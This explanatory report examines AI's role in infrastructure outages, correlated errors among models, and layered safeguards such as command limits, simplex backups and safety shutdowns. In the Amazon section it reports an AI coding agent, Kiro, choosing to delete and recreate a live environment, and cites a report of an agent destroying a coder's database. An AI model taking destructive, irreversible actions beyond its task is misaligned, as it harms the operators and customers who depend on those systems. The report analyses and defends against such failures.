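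A cheaper remedy is to add a random delay. British regulations require new home chargers to wait a random period of up to ten minutes by default. In the example, this turns a sudden jump of 700 kW into a ten-minute climb, which is easier for power stations to follow. The delay doesn't help the transformer, because all 100 cars are charging by ten past midnight.

Live prices can cause repeated swings in electricity demand. If thousands of batteries start charging when the price drops, their demand pushes the price up, so they all stop, and the price drops again. The longer the delay between a change in demand and the new price, the larger the swings can become. Better forecasting software does not necessarily prevent this if every battery uses the same forecast and none accounts for what the others will do.

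Thousands of chips in an AI data centre may train one model together. They all calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the data centre's power use can swing rapidly. ESIG, a non-profit group of energy engineers, warns that such swings can set off oscillations on the grid that damage equipment and start cascading outages.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

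An obvious response to all this is to buy from several suppliers. Whether it works depends on how often their products fail together.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a conventional program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran each one on a million test cases. Each program was very reliable, but in 1,255 cases at least two failed together, about ten times as many as expected if the failures were independent. Some inputs were harder than others, and students working separately made mistakes on the same ones.

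AI models have more in common than those students did, since developers often train them on overlapping data with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had four options, so wrong answers picked at random would have matched a third of the time.

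Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. But the larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when both company and architecture differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If a utility buys the two best models on the market, their errors may therefore overlap more than those of a good model and a mediocre one.

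The 60 percent figure covers only cases where both models are already wrong and leaves out how often that happens, so it is not the b in the beta-factor formula. It matters most to an operator who runs two models and treats disagreement as a warning. On questions like these, the operator would get no warning in most of the cases where both models were wrong.

Multiple-choice questions are also very different from pump control. The closest evidence for infrastructure comes from the weather forecasts described earlier, where AI models tended to share errors but combining an AI cyclone model with physics-based ones worked well. Adding a different kind of method may therefore provide more independence than adding a similar model from another company, which also matters for the design of backups.

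A second supplier affects the twenty towns in two separate ways. Suppose ten towns buy from each supplier, and each supplier's controller has a 1 percent chance per year of a defect that stops it everywhere.

| Arrangement | At least ten towns fail in a year | All twenty fail in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 1% | 1% |
| Two suppliers, independent defects | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two suppliers, 30% of failures shared | 1.7% | 0.3% |

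If the suppliers' defects are independent, adding a second supplier makes a serious failure in all twenty towns a hundred times less likely, but makes one in half of them twice as likely. If 30 percent of failures are shared, the risk to all twenty falls only by a factor of about three. The second supplier is still worth having if the region can cope with ten towns without water but not twenty, but it makes things worse if ten is already too many.

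Uniformity also has advantages. Engineers who maintain one product know it better, and a failure in one town can lead to a fix in every town that uses it. Waymo's recalls covered every car in its fleet because the cars shared a fault, which also meant that one software update could repair them all. Two products need two sets of tests, spare parts and training, and a small waterworks may not have the staff to maintain both well.

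Products from different suppliers may also share components. Two pump controllers from rival companies may use the same general-purpose model, cloud provider or public dataset. Northern Virginia's data centres belong to many companies, but they still disconnected from the grid when their protection responded to the same voltage dips. Before paying for a second supplier, a utility would need to know which of these the two products share, and whether their settings would make them respond differently to the same event.

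## What the record of outages says about AI's part

A list of power disturbances that involve AI could include the July 2026 disconnection of data centres in northern Virginia, because many of them run AI. However, no AI system made a decision in that event. The number of infrastructure failures AI has caused therefore depends on what "caused" means.

### Four degrees of involvement

One way to decide is to ask what would have happened if ordinary software or a person had been doing the AI's job.

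| AI's part | What the evidence would have to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI made the faulty decision | The AI chose the action that started the failure or made it worse | Waymo cars driving into closed freeway lanes |
| AI failed to cope with a fault from elsewhere | The fault would have happened anyway, but the AI handled it badly | Robotaxis stalling in the San Francisco blackout |
| AI changed the conditions | AI took no part in the events, but its use made them likelier or larger | Data centres dropping off the Virginia grid |
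| AI was merely present | Without the AI, the same thing would have happened | The American ground stop of November 2026 |

If only faulty decisions count, there is no well-documented case so far of AI starting a national or regional failure of power, water or air traffic control. The clearest cases of faulty decisions are smaller, and many are on the roads, where AI already acts without human approval.

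As more operators adopt AI, finding it in use during an outage will become weaker evidence that it contributed. If 80 percent of utilities use AI and it has no effect on reliability, about 80 percent of outages will happen at utilities that use it.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped nearly all departures across the country. The trouble began at about 3:30 pm Eastern time and flights resumed at 8:15 pm, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. It was the longest nationwide stop since the September 2001 attacks.

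The cause was a piece of maintenance at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing old copper lines with optical fibre. Each replacement needs a device that lets the older parts of the network communicate with the newer ones. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, described to Congress on 1 December what went wrong, as FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports:

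- On 21 October, a technician tried to install the device and failed.
- On 13 November he tried again, without knowing that the main fibre line had a fault. The fault kept the device from configuring itself properly.
- He forced the installation through, and a flood of messages spread across the network from a backup copper line.

The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and its older equipment became unstable. Radar and radio signals dropped in and out at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. At times this affected the primary and backup lines together, according to WHDH's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, an Associated Press report. Some radar and radio kept working throughout, and the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

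L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where it had replaced a similar device three weeks earlier. As a precaution, technicians also turned off a broadcasting function on about 60 other devices. Over three days the disruption contributed to more than 18,000 cancellations and affected 1.5 million passengers.

The companies disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. It says the switch from copper to fibre made the problem worse, and that it has asked the manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), to change the software. HPE says the device worked as the installer had configured it and that nobody has asked for a software change. HPE's chief executive added that someone had enabled multicasting, a feature that sends messages to many recipients at once, and that the device didn't need it for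 this job (AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*).

Both accounts could be partly right, because a device can work exactly as configured and still be wrong for the network around it. The same type of device had been installed in the network at least 68 times without trouble, which suggests something unusual at El Dorado, such as the faulty fibre line. But the Amarillo device also misbehaved, and Bedford's account mentions no fibre fault there.

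Bedford's findings are preliminary, but none of the competing accounts involves AI. On 2 December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for an independent investigation of L3Harris's management of the network and an audit of the FAA's oversight, according to Travel Noire (2026). Duffy is also asking Congress for about $50 billion, partly to replace the network, so an explanation that stresses old equipment suits the government.

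### SMART and the ground stop

People suspected AI because the FAA had extended an AI planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) to all 22 centres on 10 November, three days before the ground stop. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and staffing, to predict congestion and suggest better routes.

Duffy ruled out SMART as the cause on the evening of the failure. He said that it only makes recommendations and has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to track aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). According to Boston 25 News, a team at a single site near Washington sends SMART's analysis to the FAA's command centre, which sends recommendations to controllers.

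At that point officials did not know the underlying cause, so Duffy based his confidence on SMART's design. That was good but incomplete evidence, since software can disrupt a network just by sending too much traffic over it. Stronger evidence came within days, when the FAA traced the flood to two sites where L3Harris had replaced equipment, and the network settled once the contractor blocked them. Bedford's later account of the forced installation explains the flood without involving SMART.

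Lawmakers had raised concerns about SMART well before the ground stop. In early October, more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to pause it, saying that some safety staff had received only a few days' notice of its launch or none (FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*). On 13 October, 23 Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. They warned that SMART might give false safety information or interfere with controllers' decisions (MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*). They also questioned the choice of Washington's congested airspace for the first trial.

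The nationwide expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. In another letter on 24 November, 24 Democrats asked what data had justified the expansion and cited reports of retaliation against employees who raised safety concerns (CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*). At the December hearing, Bedford said a safety officer works on the project and controllers keep authority over aircraft separation. When a congressman asked which benchmarks showed SMART was ready to expand, Bedford named none, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*.

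According to the FAA's published results, SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of ten minutes each (AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). That adds up to 30 hours in seven weeks. These figures don't measure how often the tool's advice was wrong.

SMART did not cause the ground stop, but the lawmakers' questions remain open. If SMART's plan sent too many flights towards the same gap between two storms, a person would have approved it, and an investigator could reasonably record the result as human error.

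### Amazon and the Kiro coding agent

Amazon has already had a public argument over whether AI caused an outage. In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, stopped working. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to that report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a live system, and Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment. GeekWire covers both this account and Amazon's response.

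In that response, Amazon called the cause user error, "not AI". An employee role had the wrong access permissions, which the company said could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual change. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the disruption. It also denied the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the other event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

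The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon's statement disputes the cause and the scale but not that Kiro made the change. Kiro's permissions allowed it to delete the environment, but they don't explain why it did so. A human engineer with the same access could have done the same, though most would probably have tried a smaller repair first. Amazon has since required a second person's review for access to live systems, which is a sensible remedy whichever account is right.

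If the newspaper's sources are correct, AI made the faulty decision and people had left it free to act on it. Those sources are anonymous, but Amazon sells Kiro and so has an interest in clearing it of blame. In either case, a spending tool in one region is not critical infrastructure. Giving AI the same freedom at a waterworks would be much more dangerous, because deleting and rebuilding a controller's settings could leave the pumps without instructions.

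A second dispute followed in March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site, one of which lasted six hours. According to Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the incidents. Outsiders can't tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or hid an embarrassment.

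Amazon says only one of those incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still describes the cause as unrelated to AI, because its systems let one engineer's error spread further than it should have. By that reasoning, almost no mistake by an AI adviser would count as an AI failure, since a person always carries out the advice.

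### Did hurried patching cause the November outages?

The ground stop and the Microsoft outage were the largest of several failures within a week. Journalists and many officials soon blamed rushed software repairs, or patches, which they said organisations were issuing because AI was finding security flaws in old software so quickly. If they were right, AI created the pressure to patch quickly but didn't make any of the faulty decisions.

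The table gives the public explanations for the outages, mostly from *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

| Outage | Public explanation | Tied to a patch for a flaw found with AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12–13 November | Hidden defect in a network fix from the summer | Not publicly |
| FAA, 13 November | Bad installation during a line replacement | No |
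| United Airlines, 16 November | A system outage, with no further detail | Not publicly |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug affecting in-house hardware | Not publicly |
| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | Not publicly |
| Marriott, 17 November | A technical issue | Not publicly |
| National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | Scheduled maintenance | Yes |

AI's part in the NSA outage is fairly clear. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including at the NSA, did not restart properly after receiving the resulting patches. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) notes that no other recent outage had an explicit public link to AI.

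McLaughlin (2026), in *AI models are propelling rapid growth and revealing vulnerabilities*, said on NPR that most of the prominent outages came from planned updates, often patches for flaws that companies had found with AI's help. Bank executives and NSA officials reportedly gave Congress a similar explanation. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays that report and attributes the outages to updates meant to protect against AI-assisted attacks, although its headline blames AI.

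The explanation is plausible because patching has grown so much. Microsoft patched more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the security firm Qualys. One security executive said emergency patches now reach core systems within hours, often without full testing (The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026)).

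But this mechanism, though plausible, did not necessarily cause each outage. The FAA was replacing a copper line that was due to be discontinued. Microsoft had begun installing its defective fix over the summer, so October's rush cannot explain it. Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026) reports that the head of the main US bank regulator called the JPMorgan outage "an isolated incident". Clayton himself said there was no indication that the outages were related. Only one of the seven cases is confirmed, which is enough to say that patching caused some of the disruption but not that it caused most of it.

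Chance also produces clusters. *Why it feels like your favorite websites keep going down* (Eadicicco, 2025), published after three big internet outages within a month in late 2025, reported that a Cisco monitoring service had logged 12 major outages that year. At that rate, if outages happen independently, about one month in ten will have three or more. Cisco's analyst said that the number of outages had stayed consistent while more sites had come to depend on the same few providers. The cluster of November 2026 looks more unusual, but some of it probably reflects increased attention, since even a sign-in problem at a hotel chain became national news after the ground stop.

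Even the NSA outage does not show that using AI to find flaws did more harm than good. The flaw would have existed without AI, and an attacker might have found it first. A fair assessment would compare the outages that patches cause with the break-ins they prevent, which are much harder to count.

Most software flaws may not justify rushing out a patch. Of about 100,000 flaws that researchers publicly disclosed in 2026, 1,363, or 1.4 percent, were known to have been used in attacks. An operator can't know in advance exactly which flaws attackers will use, but taking longer to test a patch is usually less risky for a pumping station with no internet link than for a public website.

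### What incident databases count

Researchers who want a total usually turn to incident databases. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue opened in 2020, collects alleged harms and near harms implicating AI systems, mostly from news reports. The OECD, a group of mainly wealthy countries, has a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. Its definition of an incident covers events where AI leads to harm "directly or indirectly", and explicitly includes disruption of critical infrastructure.

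The count depends heavily on these definitions. The NSA outage is an AI incident only on a broad reading of "indirectly". A catalogue of alleged harms could even include the ground stop, because of the early suspicions about SMART. The San Francisco blackout could count as one incident, or as 1,593 if each stopped car is listed separately.

Databases built on news reports probably miss most infrastructure cases. News outlets won't report a model that slowly overdoses chlorine for six months unless someone falls ill, and a bad command that a runtime shield blocks may appear only in the plant's own logs. Companies also withhold figures, as Waymo at first did with its stalled cars. When an operator records bad AI advice as user error, a search for AI failures won't find it.

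News reports also contain mistakes that can end up in a database. Boston 25 News wrote that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had said communications issues did not cause the ground stop, which contradicts the FAA's account. Ryan reports that Mullin actually said investigators had found no evidence of a cyberattack or AI interference. A program that collected the Boston 25 article would wrongly record that Mullin had ruled out the real cause.

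Statisticians can estimate how many cases such lists miss by comparing two of them. Suppose one database contains 40 infrastructure incidents and another contains 30, with 10 in both. The first then contains a third of the incidents in the second. If it also contains a third of all incidents, the total would be 120. But this method assumes that the databases are compiled independently. When both rely on the same news coverage, they tend to include the same incidents, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

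Even a complete list of outages would not show whether AI makes infrastructure less reliable. To judge the pump controller, we would need to know how many hours it had run and how often the old fixed rules failed over a similar period. Waymo's crash figures come closer to providing this kind of information than any outage list, because they include the miles its cars drove and a comparison with human drivers.

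### Gartner's forecast for 2028

In February 2026, the research and advisory company Gartner forecast that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. According to *Gartner warns misconfigured AI could halt G20 power* (Tarre, 2026), Gartner argues that AI models are complex and opaque, that even their developers cannot always predict the effect of a small change, and that updates now spread quickly across connected systems. In Gartner's main example, a model mistakes normal electricity demand for instability and cuts power to whole regions.

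Tarre describes how such a failure could happen but gives no probability or count of past cases. The example also requires a model that can disconnect customers itself, or staff who follow its advice without checking. Grid control rooms mostly use AI for forecasting and analysis, so the power grid may be one of the less likely places for the prediction to come true by 2028.

The forecast is less extreme than it sounds, however, because one event anywhere would fulfil it. The G20 includes 19 individual countries. Over three years, that makes 57 country-years. If each country had a 1.2 percent chance of such a failure in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be

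1 − (1 − 0.012)⁵⁷ ≈ 0.50

So the forecast has an even chance of coming true if each country has such a failure about once every 83 years on average. Nobody has the data to tell whether the true rate is close to that. Configuration errors already cause large outages without AI, so a rate this high is conceivable once AI controls more equipment. No case is known so far, which suggests that the current rate may be lower.

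The forecast will be hard to judge in 2028 unless someone first settles what it means. "By 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, and "shut down" could mean a total loss of service or just a serious interruption. Gartner's analyst Wam Voster expects the cause to be an engineer's mistake, a flawed update or a misplaced decimal, any of which can also disable ordinary software. A strict test would therefore require logs showing that the AI's own output triggered the shutdown and that the service failed across most of a country. On the newspaper's account, the Kiro disruption would meet the first condition but not the second. The ground stop halted departures nationwide, but a forced router installation triggered it.

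## Backups and limits that contain a failure

A misplaced decimal point, one of the errors Gartner's analyst expects, could turn a chlorine dose of 1.5 milligrams per litre (mg/L) into 15. Whether that hurts anyone depends mostly on the equipment between the AI and the water. Engineers arrange this equipment in layers so that one can stop an error another has missed.

### Ten times the normal dose

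The waterworks in the chlorine example treats 10 million litres a day. It normally adds 1.5 mg/L of chlorine, of which the water uses up 0.5 mg/L and 1.0 mg/L remains. Then the AI controller commands a dose of 15 mg/L, which would eventually leave 14.5 mg/L in the water. Suppose the plant's safety limit is 4 mg/L.

The treated water passes through a tank of 1 million litres, which dilutes the overdose at first. If the water mixes thoroughly, the level leaving the tank after t minutes is

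14.5 − 13.5 × e^(−t/144)

The plant takes 144 minutes to treat one tankful. The level passes 4 mg/L after 36 minutes, so some layer has to work before then. Each row of the table assumes that the layers above it have failed.

| Layer | Information it uses | Response | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command limit | The dose the AI requests | Cuts the dose to 2.5 mg/L and raises an alarm | A limit set too high or in the wrong unit |
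| Backup controller | Chlorine level and water flow | Takes over and doses 1.5 mg/L | A false chlorine reading |
| Safety instrumented system | Its own chlorine sensor | Cuts power to the dosing pump and closes the plant's outlet | A sensor shared with the controllers, or a stuck valve |
| Manual operation | Alarms and a hand-held test | An operator switches the pump to manual | An alarm that nobody receives in time |
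| Separation | Reports from the affected plant | Other plants keep running on their own controls | The same faulty software at every plant |

When the safety system switches off the chlorine, it also closes the outlet, and the town draws on its hilltop tank. Just switching off the chlorine would not be enough. *How Effective is Model Predictive Control in Real-Time Water Quality Regulation?* (2020) notes that American utilities must keep a detectable amount of chlorine throughout their pipes, while large doses create by-products and spoil the taste.

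### Limits on what the AI may command

A command limit checks whether a number is within a permitted range. If the waterworks allows doses between 1.0 and 2.5 mg/L, the faulty command leaves 2.0 mg/L in the water, twice the normal level but safe. A second rule could restrict how fast the dose changes. Gipiškis and colleagues call the general principle "least privilege". The operator lists the actions an AI system needs for its job and blocks all others.

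Researchers often leave such limits out of simulations. In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026), learned controllers could inject chlorine at anything from 0 to 10,000 mg/L at five points in a simulated network. Keeping chlorine within bounds was one of five goals they balanced against each other. That is reasonable for studying trade-offs, but a real plant needs a limit that the controller cannot breach to meet other goals. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites similar evidence from work on data centres, in which correcting a controller's unsafe actions prevented far more overheating than penalising them in its reward.

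A command limit restricts the dosing rate but does not check whether water is flowing. If the flow stops, even a normal dosing rate will build up a dangerous concentration in the pipe. Guidance from the State of Connecticut therefore calls for a safeguard such as a flow switch wired in series with the dosing pump. It does not accept a link to the well pump's starter as the only protection, presumably because the starter can be on when no water is moving. New Jersey also requires an electrical link between the dosing equipment and the water pump. These safeguards would not stop the tenfold dose, because the water is flowing normally in that case.

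Physical limits are harder to misconfigure. A dosing pump that can deliver only 30 kilograms of chlorine a day cannot add more than 3 mg/L at this plant, whatever the software commands. According to Process Group's *Feed System Components*, many large sites also use a day tank, a small tank that prevents the whole chemical store from emptying into the water by accident. A day tank limits the total amount released but not the concentration. If the tank held 20 kilograms, the faulty command would empty it in 3.2 hours, by which time the water would contain about 11 mg/L.

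### A simpler controller that takes over

The simplex design lets a plant use a controller that nobody can fully verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller, a backup controller, and a monitor that switches to the backup before the system breaks a safety limit. At a waterworks, the backup could dose chlorine in fixed proportion to flow. An engineer can check that rule completely, which is impossible for most neural networks.

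The monitor has to switch to the backup while the plant is still in a state that *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls "recoverable", meaning that the plant will stay within its limits from the moment the backup takes over. Suppose the pipe leading to the tank already holds ten minutes' worth of overdosed water. The concentration in the tank will keep rising for ten minutes after the switch, so the monitor has to act by about 3.2 mg/L to keep it below 4 mg/L.

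The guarantee also depends on the backup and the monitor running correctly in every control cycle. If they share a computer with the AI, one crash could stop all three.

Some backups are too complex to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace verifying them in advance. At the waterworks, software would simulate the AI's next command followed by a period under the backup, and accept the command only if the chlorine stayed within limits throughout. If the check failed, the plant would follow the last plan that had passed. In one case study, this method prevented collisions between simulated F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

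This check is more demanding than the runtime shield on the power grid, which simulated only one step ahead. It still relies on an accurate model that includes the faults that matter. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats simplex as a practical complement to testing and verification, particularly where complete verification isn't feasible.

### An independent safety system

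To be independent, a safety instrumented system needs its own sensor, its own logic and its own means of shutting equipment down.

The IEC 61508 standard rates these systems by how often they fail when needed. At the lowest level, a system fails between one time in 10 and one time in 100, and each higher level fails a tenth as often. Engineers combine such figures to estimate the remaining risk. Suppose the AI sends a dangerous command once a year, the command limit and the backup controller each miss one in 10, and the safety system misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, a dangerous dose gets through on average once every 10,000 years.

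If the backup's monitor and the safety system share a chlorine sensor that is faulty 1 percent of the time, both fail together at least one time in 100. A dangerous dose then gets through at least once in about 1,000 years.

A sensor fault is worse still if it also causes the bad command. A dead chlorine sensor that reads zero could lead the AI to command ten times the normal dose. The monitor would find no excess chlorine, the safety system would not trip, and the high dose would look sensible on the operator's screen. The only protections left would be the command limit, the size of the pump and a hand-held test.

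A network failure can also disable several layers of protection at once. For example, the command limit might run on a central computer, while the backup controller, the alarms and the remote stop button all use the same network as the AI. If that network failed just after a bad command, the pump could keep running at the last rate it received. Putting the limit and the backup in the small controller next to the pump solves this problem. A watchdog timer there can return the pump to a fixed dose if no valid command arrives for, say, five minutes.

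### Manual control and separate sites

Manual control also works best close to the equipment, because a switch on the pump itself bypasses both the AI and the network. But someone has to reach it. If the plant is unstaffed at night and the nearest technician lives 40 minutes away, the switch does not protect against an overdose that becomes dangerous in 36 minutes.

Separation limits how far damage can spread. If twenty towns each keep their own controller and install updates one town at a time, they are less likely to all overdose their water at once. But the pipes and power lines that spread trouble also carry help, and a town with no connection to its neighbours cannot borrow their water. Valves that stay open on ordinary days but close quickly in an emergency are a compromise, provided staff test them. Divisions can fail when they are needed, as those between Microsoft's servers did in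 November.

### Backups that do not depend on the same AI

Gipiškis and colleagues recommend redundant systems that do not rely on general-purpose AI. In their example, AI controls an aircraft's landing gear, and a mechanical or hydraulic mechanism must still be able to lower the wheels if the AI fails.

Gipiškis and colleagues say that a backup should not rely on whatever made the original system fail, a principle that applies more widely than the measure's title suggests. A small neural network trained on the plant's own records could fail in the same situations as the main controller, even though it is not general-purpose AI. A fixed dosing rule contains no AI, but a broken flow meter could cause it to make errors as bad as the AI's. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise favours backups that use different algorithms or kinds of sensors over copies of the same system.

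A non-AI fallback is easiest to provide when there is a simple way to do the job, as with dosing chlorine or lowering a wheel. Driving can't be simplified like this, because recognising a police officer's hand signals or a line of cones usually takes machine learning. A simple backup with a distance sensor can brake before an obstacle but can't finish the journey, so a car's non-AI fallback is often to stop, which creates other dangers.

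### The safeguards in the December 2025 guidance

The voluntary guidance that CISA and eight other agencies published in December 2025 combines several of these layers. It advises operators to check, before adopting AI, whether an established tool would meet their needs.

- **Data flows outwards.** The plant pushes data out to the AI, preferably through one-way transfers, so the AI has no standing access to the control network.
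- **The plant can run without the AI.** Every process that uses AI needs a way to revert to ordinary automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for doing so, for example when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety standard.
- **People stay involved in active control.** Operators should limit AI control of equipment without a human in the loop. Where an AI changes the control logic itself, safety thresholds or readings from other sensors can mark the points at which a person must step in.
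- **Language models do not make safety decisions.** As noted earlier, CISA says they "almost certainly should not".
- **Staff can trace and switch off the AI.** Operators should list every AI component and whatever depends on it, and log the AI's actions under an identity of its own. They should also ask vendors for the ability to disable AI features and to run without a constant internet connection.
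- **Emergency plans cover AI failure.** Existing safety procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

A link that only sends data out of the utility's network keeps attackers out and stops an AI model in the cloud from sending the pump a bad dosing command. But it also rules out running the pump from the cloud, so a utility that wants direct AI control has to host the model on site or open a path back in.

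The advice on language models is sound, but it covers only safety decisions. It would still let a utility use a language model to draft a maintenance schedule, and a schedule that postpones a sensor check for a year also affects safety. A more serious gap is that the guidance mentions safety instrumented systems only in passing. A plant could follow its advice on reversion and still have the AI, the fallback and the emergency shutdown all depend on one sensor.

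### Learned control inside fixed limits

Cooling systems provide some of the best published evidence that AI can control physical equipment inside such limits. At Google's data centres, an AI system first recommended settings to staff, who found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that replaced it. Every five minutes, a cloud-based model chose new settings and discarded low-confidence actions. The data centre's own control system then checked the commands against a separate set of limits. Staff could take over at any time, and a breach of the limits triggered an automatic failover. Google reported average energy savings of about 30 percent compared with past performance, but other changes may have contributed.

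Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) made a fairer comparison in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They tested a related system on the cooling plants of a university and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and the ordinary rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. With the AI in control, one plant used 9 percent less energy and the other used 13 percent less.

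The AI had to obey 59 limits on its actions, such as the range of permitted temperature settings. The software guaranteed this by removing any action that broke one. Another 24 limits applied to results that the software could only predict, such as the temperature of the chilled water. It made these predictions with ten neural networks and treated disagreement among them as extra risk. If no permitted action remained, or the AI broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount, the ordinary controller took over.

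The AI kept results within their limits about as often as the ordinary controller did, and both sometimes broke them. Occasional breaches are acceptable for comfort in a shopping centre but not for chlorine levels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes that the AI was tested in two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

One of the AI's successes shows why a separate limit is still necessary. At one site, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, so the AI learned to compensate by setting the chiller 2°F higher, which saved energy. But if a technician had then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have made the water 2°F too warm until the AI adapted.

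The longest test ran in a large commercial data centre in China. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained their controller entirely on past records, so it never experimented on the live plant. The data centre's operator first let it control four cooling units in each of two server rooms, then six, then all ten or eleven. Until the last stage, the remaining units stayed under ordinary control.

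| Cooling units under AI control | Reduction in cooling energy per unit of server energy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 14–18% |
| 6 | 16% |
| All | 20–21% |

The controller ran for more than 2,000 hours without breaking a temperature limit. That is encouraging, but if violations occur independently, the record is still compatible with an average of about one violation every four weeks. The results for all units come from about three days of operation.

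Published results from water systems are more modest. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) tested learned predictions at a working drinking-water plant, as a step towards control. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) presents pump settings to operators as recommendations and introduces them gradually. The cooling results therefore support learned control within limits in general, but they are weak evidence of how well it would dose chlorine.

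### The case against strict limits

Strict limits cost money. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that Google gave up some energy savings by keeping its AI within a narrow range. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, the limits sometimes conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action. At other times, the limits blocked actions that the ordinary controller took and the AI would also have taken. The engineers then relaxed those limits.

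Human approval can also defeat the purpose of automation. A controller that changes settings every five minutes would ask for approval 288 times a day, and few people would keep checking the requests carefully. Some grid actions have to happen within milliseconds, too fast for a person to approve. Sharma and Pursiainen reserve mandatory approval for high-consequence work such as restoring or reconfiguring a service, which is a more realistic use of people's attention.

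A third objection is that backups decay when nobody uses them. Operators lose skill, and the old control rules may no longer suit a plant that has since changed. Equipment also fails unnoticed. For a shutdown system with a rate λ of hidden failures per year and a full test every T years, the average chance that it will not work when needed is roughly

λ × T / 2

If a backup develops a hidden fault once in 20 years on average and is tested every year, it has about a 1 in 40 chance of not working when needed. Testing it only every five years raises that chance to about 1 in 8.

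Using the backup regularly solves part of this problem and sacrifices little of the saving. The alternating days in the cooling experiments also kept the ordinary controller in use. A plant that ran its old controller one day a week would lose a seventh of the saving, so 13 percent would fall to about 11 percent.

These objections are strongest against tight limits on everyday settings and against approval for routine actions. They are weak against an independent shutdown system, because a well-run plant rarely comes near the point that triggers it. The waterworks loses nothing on a normal day from a cap of 2.5 mg/L. Operators can start with narrow limits on ordinary settings and widen them in steps, as the Chinese data centre did, without changing the emergency shutdown. Each step needs its own evidence, since a good record with four cooling units does not prove the AI can manage eleven.

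### When stopping is safe

Switching off the AI is usually safe if a simpler controller is ready to take over, but stopping the process it controls is safe only if the system has enough in reserve to last until someone restores the process.

| System | What happens if the process stops | Time before harm | Better fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump that fills a hilltop tank | The tank slowly empties | Hours | The old water-level rules |
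| Chlorine dosing | Chlorine in the example plant falls from 1.0 to 0.2 mg/L | Just under two hours | A fixed dose in proportion to flow |
| Data-centre cooling | Servers overheat | Often minutes | The ordinary cooling controller |
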